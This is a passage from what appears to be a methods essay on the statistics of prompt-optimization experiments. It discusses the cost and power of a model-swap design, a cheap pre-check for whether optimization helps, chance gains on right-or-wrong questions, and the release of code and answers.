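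The team could also replace the full matrix with a swap between the cheapest and the strongest model. The swap needs 16 searches and costs about $370 at half a cent per call. Its 95% interval is about ±3.5 points under the earlier assumptions, so the team could detect a large average gain but probably not a small difference between two good optimizers.

Zhang and colleagues propose a $5 check before optimizing a prompt. It compares 10 to 20 candidate prompts with the baseline on 20 questions, and optimization goes ahead only if the best candidate gains more than two points. Of their four tasks, the check correctly identified the only one on which optimization helped Haiku. But their tasks used graded scores, which vary less than right-or-wrong ones. On 20 right-or-wrong questions, the best of ten useless prompts would appear to gain about 11 points by chance if each prompt changed the result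 on one question in ten. On other tasks, the check would be more reliable with a few hundred questions and a second test of the winning prompt on new ones.

A team that can test only one model can still publish a useful result if it names the model in the claim. Others can then rerun the method on their own models, which is easier if the team releases its code, its prompts and the model's individual answers.
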